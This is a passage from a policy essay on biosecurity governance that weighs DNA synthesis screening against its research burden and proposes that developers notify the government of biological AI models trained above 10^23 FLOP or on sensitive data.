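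Screening seems to burden research less than the other approaches. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), which favours mandatory rules, cites a British analysis that put the security benefits at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. That ratio must depend on a guess about how many attacks screening would prevent, so the low burden is better established than the benefit. Screening would delay some scientists' orders, and Esvelt expects it to create a great deal of extra work for the biosafety staff at their institutions.

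*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many suppliers in poorer countries have no legal duty to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them.

### A compute threshold as a notice

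Suppose a company trains the largest protein model yet, entirely on public data and with its own money. The data controls would not apply, no funder would review the project, and managed access would be optional. A government that relied on published papers would learn of the model after its release, and DNA screening would give it no information about the model.

Requiring developers to notify the government of any biological model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would fill this gap with little effort. The government could use a short form to ask whether the training data included human viruses, what tests the developer had done and whether it planned to publish the parameters.

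The notice would do little about small models trained on dangerous measurements, and these models are the better reason for data controls. If researchers could use the most sensitive data only in secure environments, the operators of those environments would already know who was training on it. A government without such controls could also require the notice for any model trained or fine-tuned on new level 3 or 4 data, regardless of compute.

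The timing of the form would matter more than the exact number of operations. A form that arrived a month before release would give officials time to ask for further tests or for access through an online service. If the form arrived after the developer had published the parameters, officials could only record that the model existed.
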